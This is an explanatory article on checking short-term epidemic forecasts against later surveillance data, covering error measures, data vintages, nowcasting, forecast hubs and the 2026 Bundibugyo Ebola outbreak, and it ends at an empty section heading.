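# Checking short-term epidemic forecasts against later data: signed errors, 80% prediction intervals, and ensemble and scenario medians

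## What does it mean to check an epidemic forecast a week later?

An epidemic forecast is a numerical estimate of how much disease health authorities will report at a stated time in the near future. Most short-term forecasts predict the weekly number of new cases, hospital admissions or deaths. According to Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, such forecasts help officials plan operations and judge how much intervention an outbreak needs.

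*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020) defines a forecast as a quantitative statement about something not yet observed, conditional on observed data. Such a forecast is easy to check, at least in principle, by comparing it with the count that arrives a week or so later.

The number used to check a forecast is a reported count. Surveillance systems typically capture only a fraction of all cases, and Lauer and colleagues note that a holiday can lower the count with no change in how fast the disease is spreading. Someone who forecasts weekly cases is therefore predicting the count that a surveillance system will publish. Checking the forecast shows how well they predicted that count, which is not quite the same as how well they understood the epidemic.

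### The parts of a forecast

The United States Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a national influenza forecast every week during the flu season. On November 11, 2026, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) predicted 8,300 to 34,400 new laboratory-confirmed flu admissions for the week ending November 28. The forecast date is the day the forecaster issues the forecast, here November 11. The target date is the day or week the forecast covers, here the week ending November 28. The horizon is the time between them, here 17 days.

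Most of the forecasts discussed below have a horizon of about one week, but the exact number of days varies. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a public collection of forecasts described in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* (Cramer, Huang and colleagues, 2022), used weeks that run from Sunday to Saturday. Every "1 week ahead" forecast submitted between Tuesday, October 6 and Monday, October 12, 2020 was for the week ending Saturday, October 17, so the actual horizon ranged from 5 to 11 days. In the hub's European counterpart, teams submitted on Mondays, and *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* gives the one-week horizon there as 5 days. CDC's flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, had a Wednesday deadline in the 2023–24 season and counted the week ending three days later as horizon 0, so horizon 1 ended ten days after the deadline. Comparisons between projects should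 therefore use the actual number of days instead of the horizon label.

A single-number forecast doesn't show how unsure the forecaster is. Lauer and colleagues describe a dengue forecast for Singapore in which 25 cases is the most likely outcome but has only a 10% chance of being exactly right. For this reason, most forecasters now give several percentiles. The 10th percentile is the value that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 10% chance of falling at or below. The median is the 50th percentile, so the forecaster thinks the outcome is about as likely to be above it as below it.

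A prediction interval is a range between two percentiles. The 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th, leaving a 10% chance of a lower outcome and a 10% chance of a higher one. If the forecaster's probabilities are right, about four in five of these intervals should contain the outcome. To test a range, a reader needs to know whether the forecaster expected it to contain the outcome half the time or 95% of the time. CDC's summary sentence of November 11 describes its range only as "likely".

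An ensemble forecast combines several models or model runs, called its members. The CDC forecast of November 11, for example, combined 46 forecasts from 36 modeling groups. A baseline is a deliberately simple forecast that a useful model should beat. The COVID-19 hub's baseline used the latest observed value as its central estimate for the coming weeks and based its uncertainty on the size of past week-to-week changes.

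A forecast predicts what will happen, so later data can support or contradict it. A scenario projection describes what would happen if stated assumptions held, without claiming that they will. For example, *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026) projected the size of that outbreak over three months with 20%, 50%, 70% or 95% of patients in isolation, but did not predict which percentage would be isolated.

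### The check, step by step

The forecaster first stores the dated forecast where nobody can alter it unnoticed, before the outcome is known. People who know the outcome can unintentionally tune a model to it, and a close fit to old data is weak evidence of skill. Lauer and colleagues illustrate this with their own work on yearly dengue hemorrhagic fever in 76 Thai provinces. Of their 202 candidate models, the one that fitted the 2000–2009 data most closely used 14 explanatory variables, but a model with one variable had the least error on the 2010–2014 data, which they had set aside for testing. They consider retrospective exercises useful for research but hold that, strictly speaking, these are not forecasting.

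At the same time, the forecaster fixes the data source and a precise definition of the target. In the COVID-19 hub, "COVID-19 deaths next week" meant the cumulative deaths reported by one Saturday minus those reported by the Saturday before, in a dataset that Johns Hopkins University compiled from state and local health departments. This total includes all deaths reported during the week, even if some happened earlier. Several organizations were publishing national counts at the time, so a forecaster who chose the source afterwards could pick the one that made the forecast look most accurate.

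The hub had trouble with this step at first because it began accepting forecasts of hospital admissions in March 2020, before the federal dataset that later served as the standard was available. The organizers only began steering teams toward that dataset in November. It is harder to tell exactly what quantity the admissions forecasts made between those months were meant to predict.

Once the source publishes the count, the forecaster records the forecast median minus the observed count, and whether the observed count fell inside the 80% interval. Agencies often revise their counts, so the forecaster should also record which version of the data the observed count came from.

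A single comparison is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a perfect forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five. The forecast may also have changed the outcome. If officials act on a forecast of rising cases and prevent the rise, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. Lauer and colleagues report that researchers have called this feedback the main difference between forecasting epidemics and forecasting the weather. The effect is probably modest over one week, since many of the people who will be counted next week are already infected.

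The last step is to add the result to a running record of every forecast. People most easily get this step wrong, and leaving out forecasts afterwards can make almost any forecaster look competent. Suppose a forecaster issues 60 intervals at the 80% level and only 36 of them, or 60%, contain the outcome. If the forecaster then drops 15 of the 24 misses, 36 of the remaining 45 intervals contain the outcome, which is exactly 80%. A reader who sees only those 45 can't tell that any were dropped.

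This can happen without dishonesty. A team may exclude a week because the data looked odd or because it has since fixed a fault in the model, and it will think of such reasons more readily after a miss than after a success. Not forecasting in difficult weeks has a similar effect, as does running ten models and presenting only the one that did best at the end of the season. A critic who collects only the well-known failures distorts the record in the opposite direction.

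In December 2021, CDC openly stopped communicating COVID-19 case forecasts because they had proved unreliable. The old forecasts remained in the hub's files, so anyone can still score them.

### Forecast hubs

Individual teams can keep such a record, but outsiders have to trust it. Forecast hubs remove much of that difficulty. Kerr and colleagues define a hub as a central data portal for collecting, analyzing and communicating the output of many models. FluSight, which CDC launched in 2013, was one of the earliest outbreak hubs. CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started the COVID-19 hub in April 2020. In the first month, the hub's staff gathered forecasts from teams' public websites and converted them by hand, but from May the teams had to submit their own. By May 3, 2022, the hub held more than 6,600 files from 110 models, containing over 92 million individual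 predictions.

The common format makes a collection of this size usable. Each row of a COVID-19 hub file holds one number, and the other columns identify it: the forecast date, the target and horizon, the end date of the target week, the place, and whether the number is a single best estimate or a percentile, and which percentile. A program can match each row to the observed value for the same place and week. Teams could give up to 7 percentiles for cases and up to 23 for deaths and admissions. Both sets include the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, so a team that filled in the full set supplied a median and an 80% interval.

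The format does not record the shape of a distribution beyond the outermost percentiles or how different outcomes move together. A reader can check the admissions and deaths forecasts separately, but cannot tell whether the team expected both to be high at once.

The hub's rules address most of the ways to spoil a record described above. Cramer and colleagues explain that a file had to arrive within two days of the forecast date written in it. The organizers accepted occasional late files until January 2021, and after that made only two exceptions. New teams could add older forecasts if they had public evidence of having made them in real time. A team that found a bug could send a correction if it affirmed that it had used only the data available at the original date, and the hub kept both versions. Automatic checks rejected files for faulty formatting, but not for implausible values or the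 forecaster's lack of credentials. Each team also had to name one "primary" model, and only primary models entered the evaluations, so a team could not submit many variants and take credit for the luckiest.

Teams don't have to submit forecasts every week, and the number of COVID-19 case forecasts from primary models ranged from 14 to 39 a week. Two teams' average results may therefore cover different weeks, some much harder to forecast than others.

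Hubs have since become a standard format for coordinating this kind of work, according to Schienle (2026), who presents a German hub for respiratory infections. Nearly two dozen collaborative and local hubs now share the open-source file standards and software that Kerr and colleagues describe, including hubs that serve the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the California Department of Public Health. Kerr and colleagues acknowledge that hubs are hard to set up in low-income settings, where the burden of infectious disease is often heaviest, because a good ensemble needs several funded modeling teams.

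Ordinary readers can move the forecast date back on CDC's flu page and compare earlier forecasts with the data that followed. A separate CDC page, *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026*, still shows that day's forecast range of 4,100 to 24,000 admissions for the week ending February 28. Researchers can go back much further, and *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes ten seasons of submitted forecasts.

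### An eight-week example

The following record is invented, and later sections use its numbers to demonstrate each calculation. A forecaster predicts weekly hospital admissions in one region, always one week ahead, and keeps all eight forecasts.

| Target week | Observed admissions | Forecast median | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 70–115 |
| 2 | 140 | 115 | 90–150 |
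| 3 | 200 | 160 | 125–205 |
| 4 | 280 | 230 | 180–270 |
| 5 | 340 | 330 | 255–425 |
| 6 | 350 | 410 | 320–525 |
| 7 | 300 | 380 | 310–490 |
| 8 | 240 | 260 | 200–335 |

Each row pairs a forecast with the count observed a week later. For week 3, the forecaster issued a median of 160 and an interval of 125 to 205 when the latest count was week 2's 140 admissions. The observed count for week 3 was 200. A baseline that repeats the latest count would have forecast 140 for week 3 and 200 for week 4, so its forecasts would always lag the observed counts by one week.

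## Which later number should the forecast be compared with?

The eight-week example has one observed count for each week. Real surveillance systems often have several counts for the same week, because health authorities revise them after publication. A data vintage is the version of a data series as it stood on a given day. Suppose the 280 admissions in week 4 are the settled count, and the authority first published 260. The forecast for that week had a median of 230 and an 80% interval of 180 to 270. The signed error (forecast minus observed) is −30 against the first vintage and −50 against the later one, and the interval contains only the first count.

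### The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak

The Ebola outbreak that the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared on May 15, 2026 shows how much can depend on this choice. Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus with no licensed vaccine of its own, caused the outbreak. By December 2, the authorities had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026).

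Most of the published case counts come from numbered situation reports, which the DRC's national public health institute issues almost every day. Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, analyzed the reports from the first two months. Global.health's *Ebola BVD* (2026) is a case-by-case list that draws on the same reports, and its curators keep notes on the problems they find.

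| Data up to | Cumulative confirmed cases in the DRC | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 14 | 8 | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
| June 13 | 782 | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
| July 14 | 2,073 | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
| July 30 | 3,605 | WHO |
| August 12 | 4,665 | WHO |
| August 26 | 5,794 | WHO |
| November 14 | 11,376 | Global.health |
| December 2 | 12,550 | WHO |

### Why published counts change

Health authorities always count a case some time after the person falls ill. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) gives April 24 as the earliest documented symptom onset. The national laboratory first detected the virus on May 14, so a person who fell ill on April 24 could not have entered the confirmed count for at least 20 days.

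That case belongs to April in a series arranged by date of onset, and to May or later in one arranged by date of report. The onset series follows the epidemic more closely, but its latest weeks are always incomplete and keep rising as late reports arrive. The report series is complete much sooner, but it mixes new illnesses with old ones. WHO plots this outbreak's confirmed cases by date of reporting. Global.health's curators enter a date for every death and use the date of the report when they have nothing more specific. Their list is therefore poorly suited to checking a forecast of how many people will die in a given week, though it may be suitable for checking a forecast of how many deaths the authorities will report.

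Backlogs are a more abrupt form of delay. The national total jumped on July 22, mainly because officials had finished bringing the provincial databases into line with the national one, according to situation report 69, cited by Global.health. Some health zones' counts went down. WHO warns that the spike includes cases from earlier in the outbreak. Anyone who calculated that week's new cases by subtracting one total from the next would have counted these old cases as new, and a good forecast would have looked much too low.

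Reclassification can also lower a count. A suspected case is a person whose illness fits the case definition but who has no laboratory confirmation yet, and officials discard the case if testing rules the disease out. In late May, WHO (2026) reported 906 suspected cases in the DRC, compared with 134 confirmed cases in the DRC and Uganda combined. Global.health's list still contains those 906 suspected cases, with data up to May 27. Later situation reports gave suspected cases only by province or for the whole country, so the curators could not work out which of the 906 to discard. They describe their suspected count as a partial snapshot. A forecaster who predicted "suspected cases" in late May would have had to specify whether discarded cases still counted, and a fall in the total would not be evidence that the epidemic was shrinking.

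Some changes are errors. In situation report 59, the health zones of Ituri province added up to 1,706 confirmed cases, but the report gave 1,772 for the province. The curators could not reconcile the two and left out the whole report. The gap of 66 cases is under 4% of the provincial total, but it is nearly a quarter of the 281 cases the whole country added between July 8 and July 14, so it matters a great deal when checking a one-week forecast.

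Outsiders cannot always undo such changes. Mwenebitu and colleagues had no log of revisions and could not tell the size or direction of the corrections. They also lacked 8 of the first 61 situation reports. They therefore did not automatically treat the difference between two successive totals as a count of new cases.

### The first published value or a settled one

Scoring a forecast against the first published value measures how well the forecaster predicted the number officials would announce. The score can be calculated as soon as that number is published, and nobody can later choose whichever version of the data makes the forecast look best. But the score also reflects reporting irregularities. If a laboratory closes for three days, the announced count drops and the forecast appears too high, even if the forecaster correctly predicted how many people would fall ill.

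A settled value is the count after most late reports and corrections have arrived. Comparing a forecast with it shows how well the forecaster predicted what happened in the target week, as far as surveillance can establish that. This is usually what a hospital manager cares about, since patients occupy beds even when they are reported late. The drawback is that evaluators have to wait, and they have to decide when a count is settled. Before the first forecast, they might write down a rule such as "use the value as it stood eight weeks after the target week".

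Comparing forecasts with first published counts rather than revised ones can change the direction of a forecaster's apparent bias. Suppose the first counts for a disease are usually 10% too low. A forecaster who corrects for this will tend to overestimate the first counts, while one who ignores it will tend to underestimate the revised counts. Both may be predicting their intended target well, but scoring them against the same version of the data will make one of them look biased.

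It therefore seems best to score a forecast against the value specified in its target definition and to record the other value alongside it. If the definition doesn't specify a vintage, the checker should report the results against both values.

Waiting does not always correct the data. More than three weeks after the July reconciliation, WHO (2026) was still plotting the old cases on July 22 instead of on the dates they occurred. A checker could use the separate tables of cases from the last 24 hours, if those tables leave out the old cases. Global.health relied on such a table when another harmonization disturbed the data in late October, and warns that its totals may no longer match the official ones for that period. Alternatively, the checker could mark the week as affected by a known change in the data and give results with and without it, which is defensible if the same rule applies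 to hits and misses.

A checker also needs the data vintage that the forecaster had on the forecast date. Researchers often test a new model by running it on past weeks. If they feed it today's corrected series, it uses information that nobody had at the time. A forecast for late July that starts from corrected June counts, for example, has an advantage over every forecast people actually issued in July.

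### Nowcasting

Forecasters know that their latest counts are incomplete, and many of them estimate the missing part before looking ahead. This is called nowcasting. In its simplest form:

nowcast = count so far ÷ share of the final count usually reported by this point

In week 3 of the example, the settled count is 200 admissions. Suppose that only 160 had been reported by the forecast date, and that in past weeks 80% of the final count had arrived by the same stage. The nowcast is then 160 ÷ 0.8 = 200, which equals the settled count.

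Now suppose that hospitals are slower than usual and only 144 admissions have been reported. The same rule gives 180, which is 10% too low. A forecaster who expects admissions to keep growing at the latest rate in week 4 will calculate a growth factor of 180 ÷ 140 = 1.29 and forecast 180 × 1.29, or about 231. With a correct nowcast, the same method would have given about 286, close to the observed count of 280.

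The 10% error in the nowcast has become a 19% shortfall in the forecast, because the faulty number enters twice, once as the starting level and once in the growth rate. Log errors (the natural logarithm of forecast divided by observed value) make this easy to see, since they add up:

log error of forecast = log error of starting level + log error of growth factor

Here both terms on the right, measured against the values that complete data would have given, are ln(0.9), or about −0.105, so the forecast's error is about −0.21. A forecaster who takes the growth rate from another source, or averages it over several weeks, will pass less of the nowcast error on to the forecast.

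Skipping the nowcast is usually worse. Without a correction to the 160 reported admissions, the growth factor is 160 ÷ 140 = 1.14 and the forecast is 183, which is 35% below the outcome. Incomplete data can even make a growing epidemic appear to shrink.

*Planetary Prediction Engine* (2026), which presents an automated system for geographic prediction, describes a version of this two-step process tested on hotspots in three DRC provinces during the Bundibugyo outbreak. The researchers first nowcast the cases in each affected zone to adjust for reporting delays. They then projected those cases forward using the generation time, the interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. They tried average generation times of 12.0, 15.3 and 18.0 days, and grouped the results into one-week and two-week horizons. In this kind of calculation, a nowcast that is 20% low in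 every recent week makes the projected infection pressure 20% low as well. An error in only the latest week has a smaller effect, because people infected earlier also contribute.

A forecast interval should reflect the uncertainty in the nowcast. If a forecaster treats the estimated 200 as a completed count, the interval will usually be too narrow. Some software, such as epiforecasts' *EpiNow2*, handles nowcasting and forecasting together, accounting for reporting delays and for the cases still missing from recent counts.

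Nowcasts can be checked like forecasts, by comparing them with the settled count. epinowcast's *Example nowcast performance evaluation for model specification* demonstrates this over several nowcast dates. Keeping the nowcast scores helps explain a bad forecast. In the slow-reporting example, the forecaster's idea about growth was sound, but the estimate of the present was wrong. The forecast error alone would not show this.

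### New cases and cumulative totals

Outbreak bulletins tend to lead with the cumulative total, and a forecast of that total can look much more accurate than it is. On July 14, the DRC had 2,073 confirmed cases. Suppose a forecaster predicted 300 new cases for the following week and 400 occurred. The forecast total is 2,373 and the observed total is 2,473. The signed error is −100 cases for both new cases and the total, but that is 25% of the observed new cases and only 4% of the observed total. The log error is −0.29 for new cases and −0.04 for the total.

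The general relation is:

percentage error in total = percentage error in new cases × (new cases ÷ observed total)

New cases usually make up a smaller share of the cumulative total as an outbreak goes on, so forecasts of the total look increasingly accurate. In the week ending November 14, the DRC reported 456 new cases, bringing its total to 11,376. A forecast of no new cases that week would have underestimated the total by 4%.

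Mwenebitu and colleagues fitted a growth curve to the data available on several earlier dates and compared each result with the July 14 total. The curve based on data through situation report 55, six days before, gave a total of about 1,957 cases, which was 5.6% too low. The total at that point was 1,792, so the curve implied about 165 further cases, 41% fewer than the 281 the authorities reported.

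The cumulative figures also make the curve's improvement look larger than it was. Between the fits made 17 and six days before the target date, the error in the total fell from 21.9% to 5.6%, but the implied error in new cases fell only from 57% to 41%. Part of the error in new cases may have existed before the forecast period began, since a fitted curve doesn't have to pass through the latest count. Even the curve fitted to all the data through July 14 gave 2,024 cases for that day, 49 below the reported total.

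For a one-week forecast, the sensible target is the number of new cases. If a forecaster gives only a total, the checker can subtract the latest total known on the forecast date from both the forecast and the outcome. This works only if nobody revised the earlier cases in between. If the forecast period includes July 22, the subtraction would count the whole backlog as new cases.

### Reported cases and infections

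The official count left out many infections in this outbreak. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026) summarizes several estimates of the total. Imperial College London estimated that the true number of infections on May 16 was 1.2 to 2.4 times the reported number. The modeling group epiforecasts later estimated 2,321 to 8,011 infections by June 13 (90% credible interval), or 3.0 to 10.2 times the 782 confirmed cases. *Ebola Outbreak May Be Three Times The Official Size* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Yap Boum of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention said in August that only 30–40% of cases were being detected.

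These figures depend on strong assumptions. For example, Imperial College London (2026) based one of its methods on cases confirmed outside the DRC, which requires an estimate of how many people cross the border. Because the figures are estimates rather than observations, they cannot settle whether a forecast was right.

A forecast of reported cases should not be faulted for missing unreported infections. On June 18, five days after the epiforecasts estimate, the confirmed total was 933. A forecast of 150 new confirmed cases over those five days would have been excellent, since the observed number was 151. This would be true even if there were really 8,000 infections, because the forecast made no claim about total infections. Likewise, an estimate of 5,000 infections is not an overestimate just because laboratories had confirmed 933.

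Unreported cases still matter to the forecaster because the share of cases that laboratories detect can change. If that share stays constant, reported cases grow at about the same rate as infections, but if testing expands, they can grow faster. WHO attributed most of the increase in late July to the spread of the outbreak and part of it to wider surveillance and more laboratory capacity. Someone forecasting reported cases has to anticipate both, because a forecast that misses an expansion of testing is wrong about reported cases even if it is right about transmission.

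### An archive of forecasts and their inputs

The epiforecasts estimate comes from *BVDOutbreakSize* (2026), a public project by Sam Abbott, Kath Sherratt, Samuel Brand and Sebastian Funk. A language model drafted its code and analysis, which people then reviewed and revised. The project fits one model to several data streams at once: suspected cases, suspected deaths, confirmed cases and confirmed deaths in the DRC, and the cases and deaths exported to Uganda. From these it estimates the number of infections and forecasts each stream over the coming week.

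With separate forecasts, a checker can compare the forecast of confirmed cases with the reported number of confirmed cases, which avoids confusing infections with reports. The suspected streams supplied most of the information in the model, but they are harder to check because by early June the latest published suspected counts were already older than the confirmed ones.

Each update to the main version of the project's code produces a new archived release, which contains the result tables, a sample of the model's estimates, the full report and the exact input file of observed counts. Someone checking an old forecast can see which version of the data the model used and rerun the code from that release. Running today's code on the old data would test a different model from the one that produced the forecast.

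The report also has a section on how its estimates have changed across releases. That comparison can show whether the estimated size of the outbreak was stable as data accumulated, but agreement between two estimates does not show that a forecast was correct. To check the one-week forecasts, a reader would compare the forecast of confirmed cases from one release with the observed counts in the input file of a later one. The repository had 47 tagged versions by June 8, less than three weeks after its creation, so several forecasts may cover the same week. The reader should decide in advance how to choose among them, for example by using the last release before each Monday.

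## What does a plot of signed errors show?

Once a checker has chosen the observed count for each week, the simplest check is to subtract that count from the forecast and plot the differences over time. The plot shows whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and at what stage of the epidemic.

### Three ways to measure an error

The three common measures of a single error all compare the forecast, usually its median, with the observed count:

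signed error = forecast − observed

relative error = (forecast − observed) ÷ observed

log error = ln(forecast ÷ observed)

All three are negative for an underestimate and positive for an overestimate. EUMeTrain's *Linear bias*, a training page on checking weather forecasts, and *Error measures*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, use forecast minus observation, which gives the same signs. Some authors subtract the other way round, which makes an overestimate negative. Course slides on health forecasting from DHIS2, a health-data platform, do this, as does another chapter of the demand forecasting textbook. Before interpreting someone else's plot, it helps to find one week in which the forecast was clearly too high and see which side of zero its point is on.

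Relative error is easy to understand but lopsided. Suppose a hospital reports 200 admissions. A forecast of 100 has a relative error of −50% and a forecast of 400 has one of +100%, although both are off by a factor of two. A forecast can't go below zero, so its relative error can't go below −100%, but it has no upper limit. A forecast of 1,000 would have a relative error of +400%.

Forecasters can reduce their average absolute percentage error by aiming low. *Error measures* shows this with a die, whose average roll is 3.5. Always forecasting 3.5 gives an average absolute percentage error of 71%. Always forecasting 4 raises it to 81%, but always forecasting 2 lowers it to 52%, even though four of the six faces are higher than 2.

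Log errors treat half and double alike, as −0.69 and +0.69. For small errors they are nearly the same as relative errors, so a log error of −0.05 means about 5% too low. They also have a useful epidemiological meaning, which Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, derive. If the forecast starts from the correct current level, then:

log error = horizon × (forecast growth rate − actual growth rate)

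In week 3 of the eight-week example, the latest count was 140 and the forecast was 160, which implies a growth rate of ln(160 ÷ 140) = 0.134 per week. The observed count of 200 implies a rate of 0.357. The log error is the forecast rate minus the observed rate, or −0.223.

A count of zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues first add 1 to every forecast and observation. By their rule of thumb, this makes little difference to counts above 5 and almost none to counts above 50.

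| Target week | Observed | Forecast median | Signed error | Relative error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | −10 | −10% | −0.11 |
| 2 | 140 | 115 | −25 | −18% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 200 | 160 | −40 | −20% | −0.22 |
| 4 | 280 | 230 | −50 | −18% | −0.20 |
| 5 | 340 | 330 | −10 | −3% | −0.03 |
| 6 | 350 | 410 | +60 | +17% | +0.16 |
| 7 | 300 | 380 | +80 | +27% | +0.24 |
| 8 | 240 | 260 | +20 | +8% | +0.08 |

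In counts, the week 7 error (+80 admissions) is twice the size of the week 3 error (−40). In logs, the two are almost the same size, at +0.24 and −0.22. Count errors are more useful for staffing beds, while log errors are better for judging how well the forecaster anticipated growth and decline.

### Averages that cancel

Two averages summarize a set of signed errors:

mean signed error = sum of the signed errors ÷ number of forecasts

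mean absolute error = sum of the errors without their signs ÷ number of forecasts

In the example, the mean signed error is 25 ÷ 8, or about +3 admissions, and the mean absolute error is 295 ÷ 8, or about 37. The forecasts were too low for five weeks in a row and then too high for three. The mean signed error is small only because the total errors in the two runs happen to be about the same size, so it doesn't show the bias in either run.

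Even the sign of the average error depends on the scale. The mean log error is −0.035, which means the forecasts were about 3% too low on average in proportional terms. They were slightly too high on average when the errors are measured in counts.

A baseline that repeats the latest count produces this cancellation by construction. Its error each week is last week's count minus this week's, so adding the errors cancels the intermediate counts and leaves the first count minus the last. From week 2 to week 8 the baseline's errors are −40, −60, −80, −60, −10, +50 and +60. They add up to −140, which is the week 1 count of 100 minus the week 8 count of 240. If admissions had fallen back to 100 by week 8, the baseline's mean signed error over the wave would have been zero, however large its weekly errors.

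A biased forecast can be more accurate than an unbiased one. In an example from *Error measures*, the outcome alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has a mean signed error of zero and a mean absolute error of 1. A forecast that alternates with the outcome but is always 0.5 too low is biased, but its mean absolute error is only 0.5.

Reporting both averages therefore seems best. Evaluations often give only absolute errors, which don't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. For example, the main list of error measures in *A Framework for Evaluating Epidemic Forecasts* (Tabataba and colleagues, 2017) uses only absolute values, though the supporting information includes some signed versions.

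A running total of signed errors can reveal a series of errors in one direction before later errors cancel them out. *Error measures* recommends a tracking signal, the sum of all signed errors so far divided by the mean absolute error so far, and treats values that stay beyond ±4 as evidence of bias. In the example, the signal reaches −5 in week 5 and is back near zero by week 7. However, while all the errors have the same sign, the size of the signal equals the number of forecasts. If the first five forecasts are all underestimates, the signal will therefore pass the limit, even if each is off by a single admission.

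### Drawing and reading the plot

The vertical axis shows the error, with a clear line at zero, and the horizontal axis shows the target date, because that is the week whose count the forecaster got wrong. The epidemic curve should appear directly above or below on the same dates, so that readers can tell whether a run of negative errors happened during growth or decline.

Each horizon needs its own panel, because errors usually grow with the horizon. Funk, Camacho and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts*, examined weekly Ebola forecasts for the Western Area of Sierra Leone in 2014–15. For the best-calibrated version of their transmission model, the mean absolute error of the median was 42 cases at one week, 65 at two weeks and 93 at three. If all horizons shared one panel, forecasting would appear worse in months with more three-week forecasts.

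A run of errors on one side of zero shows that something was persistently wrong, but doesn't identify the cause. In weeks 2 to 4 of the example, the errors were all negative because the forecaster expected admissions to grow by about 15% a week, and they grew by about 40%. An incomplete count on each forecast date could produce the same run, so the nowcasts need checking too.

**A change of sign at the peak** is typical of forecasters who extend the recent trend. Comparing their errors with the baseline's shows when this helped and when it hurt. In the example, the forecaster had smaller errors than the baseline each week from week 2 to week 5. In week 6, when admissions levelled off, the forecaster was 60 too high and the baseline only 10 too low.

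Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, found this pattern in real forecasts, mainly those made about two weeks ahead. They compared forecasts by volunteers and researchers, a transmission model, and an ensemble of other teams' models. The human forecasts and the ensemble both underestimated German cases throughout October 2020. None of the forecasts predicted the November peak, and all badly overestimated cases after it. Over the whole study period, October to March, however, the ensemble's case forecasts showed no systematic bias.

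Errors can also change sign away from a peak. In early January 2021, all the approaches predicted that German deaths would start to fall two to three weeks earlier than they did. When deaths did not fall as predicted, the human forecasters and the transmission model overcorrected and predicted too many deaths in the following weeks.

**Errors normally grow with the counts**, so larger errors do not by themselves mean that the forecaster is getting worse. Bosse and colleagues (2023) scored the European COVID-19 hub's ensemble with a measure that extends absolute error to the whole forecast distribution. Their fitted curve of score against forecast size implies that a one-week case forecast ten times as large had a score about 7.5 times as large. If a second plot, on the log scale, shows errors that stay about the same size while the count errors grow, the forecaster's proportional accuracy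 has not changed.

The log plot also shows failures at low counts. In July 2021, the hub's two-week forecasts for Germany missed the start of a rise, an error that was small in counts but large in logs. Missed peaks contributed heavily to the scores in counts but much less to those in logs.

When a single error stands out, the first thing to check is the observed count. If an authority reports 50 of one week's cases a week late, a good forecast will look 50 too high for that week and 50 too low for the next. Two large errors of opposite sign in successive weeks therefore suggest a reporting delay. Reporting problems are common. In the European data, Bosse and colleagues (2023) removed an average of 12 of 92 weekly case counts per country, nearly all because the hub had marked them as anomalies.

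If the count is sound, the forecast may contain a mistake. Bosse and colleagues also removed a few obviously faulty forecasts to study scoring methods under ordinary conditions. They say a regular evaluation should usually keep such forecasts, since a decision-maker who relied on one would have suffered the consequences.

### Why successive errors are not independent

Successive weekly errors share causes, so eight of them are not eight separate tests. The forecaster uses the same model each week, on mostly the same data, and growth rates tend to persist. A model that underestimates growth this week will probably do so next week as well. If the signs were independent coin tosses, a record of eight would have at most one change of sign only once in 16 times, and such a record would be fairly good evidence of a pattern. Shared causes make long runs of the same sign more likely, so the evidence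 is weaker than that.

With horizons longer than one week, even an ideal forecaster's successive errors are related. For example, two-week forecasts for weeks 5 and 6 are issued after weeks 3 and 4. An unexpected jump in week 5 comes after both forecasts, so it pushes both errors in the same direction. One-week forecasts avoid this overlap only if each count arrives before the next forecast, which a reporting delay can prevent.

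The correlation between each error in the example and the next is about 0.62. A common rough correction for dependence is:

effective number = number of errors × (1 − correlation) ÷ (1 + correlation)

This gives about 1.9. Eight points are too few to estimate the correlation well, but the answer is reasonable because the record covers one period of growth and one turning point, which provide roughly two pieces of information about the forecaster's bias. Adding more regions helps less if the same wave passes through all of them. A record covering several waves is much better evidence.

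Dependence between errors also makes it risky to correct forecasts by adding back the recent error. By week 4, the forecasts had been 18% to 20% too low for three weeks. Raising the next two medians by 20% in response would have changed the week 5 error from −10 to +56 and the week 6 error from +60 to +142.

### Bias across the whole forecast distribution

The errors above use only the median. Funk and colleagues define a bias measure that uses the whole forecast distribution. Their formula for counts amounts to:

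bias = forecast probability of a higher count − forecast probability of a lower count

The measure is 0 if the forecaster put equal probability above and below the observed count, +1 if the entire distribution was above it, and −1 if the entire distribution was below it. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes free software that calculates the measure, even for forecasts given only as percentiles.

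In week 6 of the example, the observed count of 350 is between the 10th percentile (320) and the median (410). Linear interpolation puts it at about the 23rd percentile, so the bias is 0.77 − 0.23, or roughly +0.53. In week 7, the observed count of 300 is below the 10th percentile (310), so the bias is above +0.8.

The measure does not give the size of an error. A very narrow forecast that is five admissions too high can score +1, while a wide forecast that is 80 too high might score only +0.3.

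For the Sierra Leone model described above, Funk and colleagues found an average bias of 0.13 at one week, 0.20 at two and 0.30 at three. They identified this version of the model afterwards; the forecasts they published during the epidemic came from a different one. A bias of 0.13 means that, on average, about 56% of the forecast probability was above the observed count and 44% below it, not that the forecasts were 13% too high.

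Their comparison also included a simple model that expected no change from the latest week. Its one-week bias was only −0.02, the closest to zero of the four models. But its mean absolute error was 47 cases, slightly worse than the transmission model's 42, and its stated probabilities matched the outcomes less well. A forecast of no change should have a near-zero bias over an epidemic that rose and then fell, for the same reason that the baseline's signed errors cancel.

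### A rolling-origin test in the Bundibugyo outbreak

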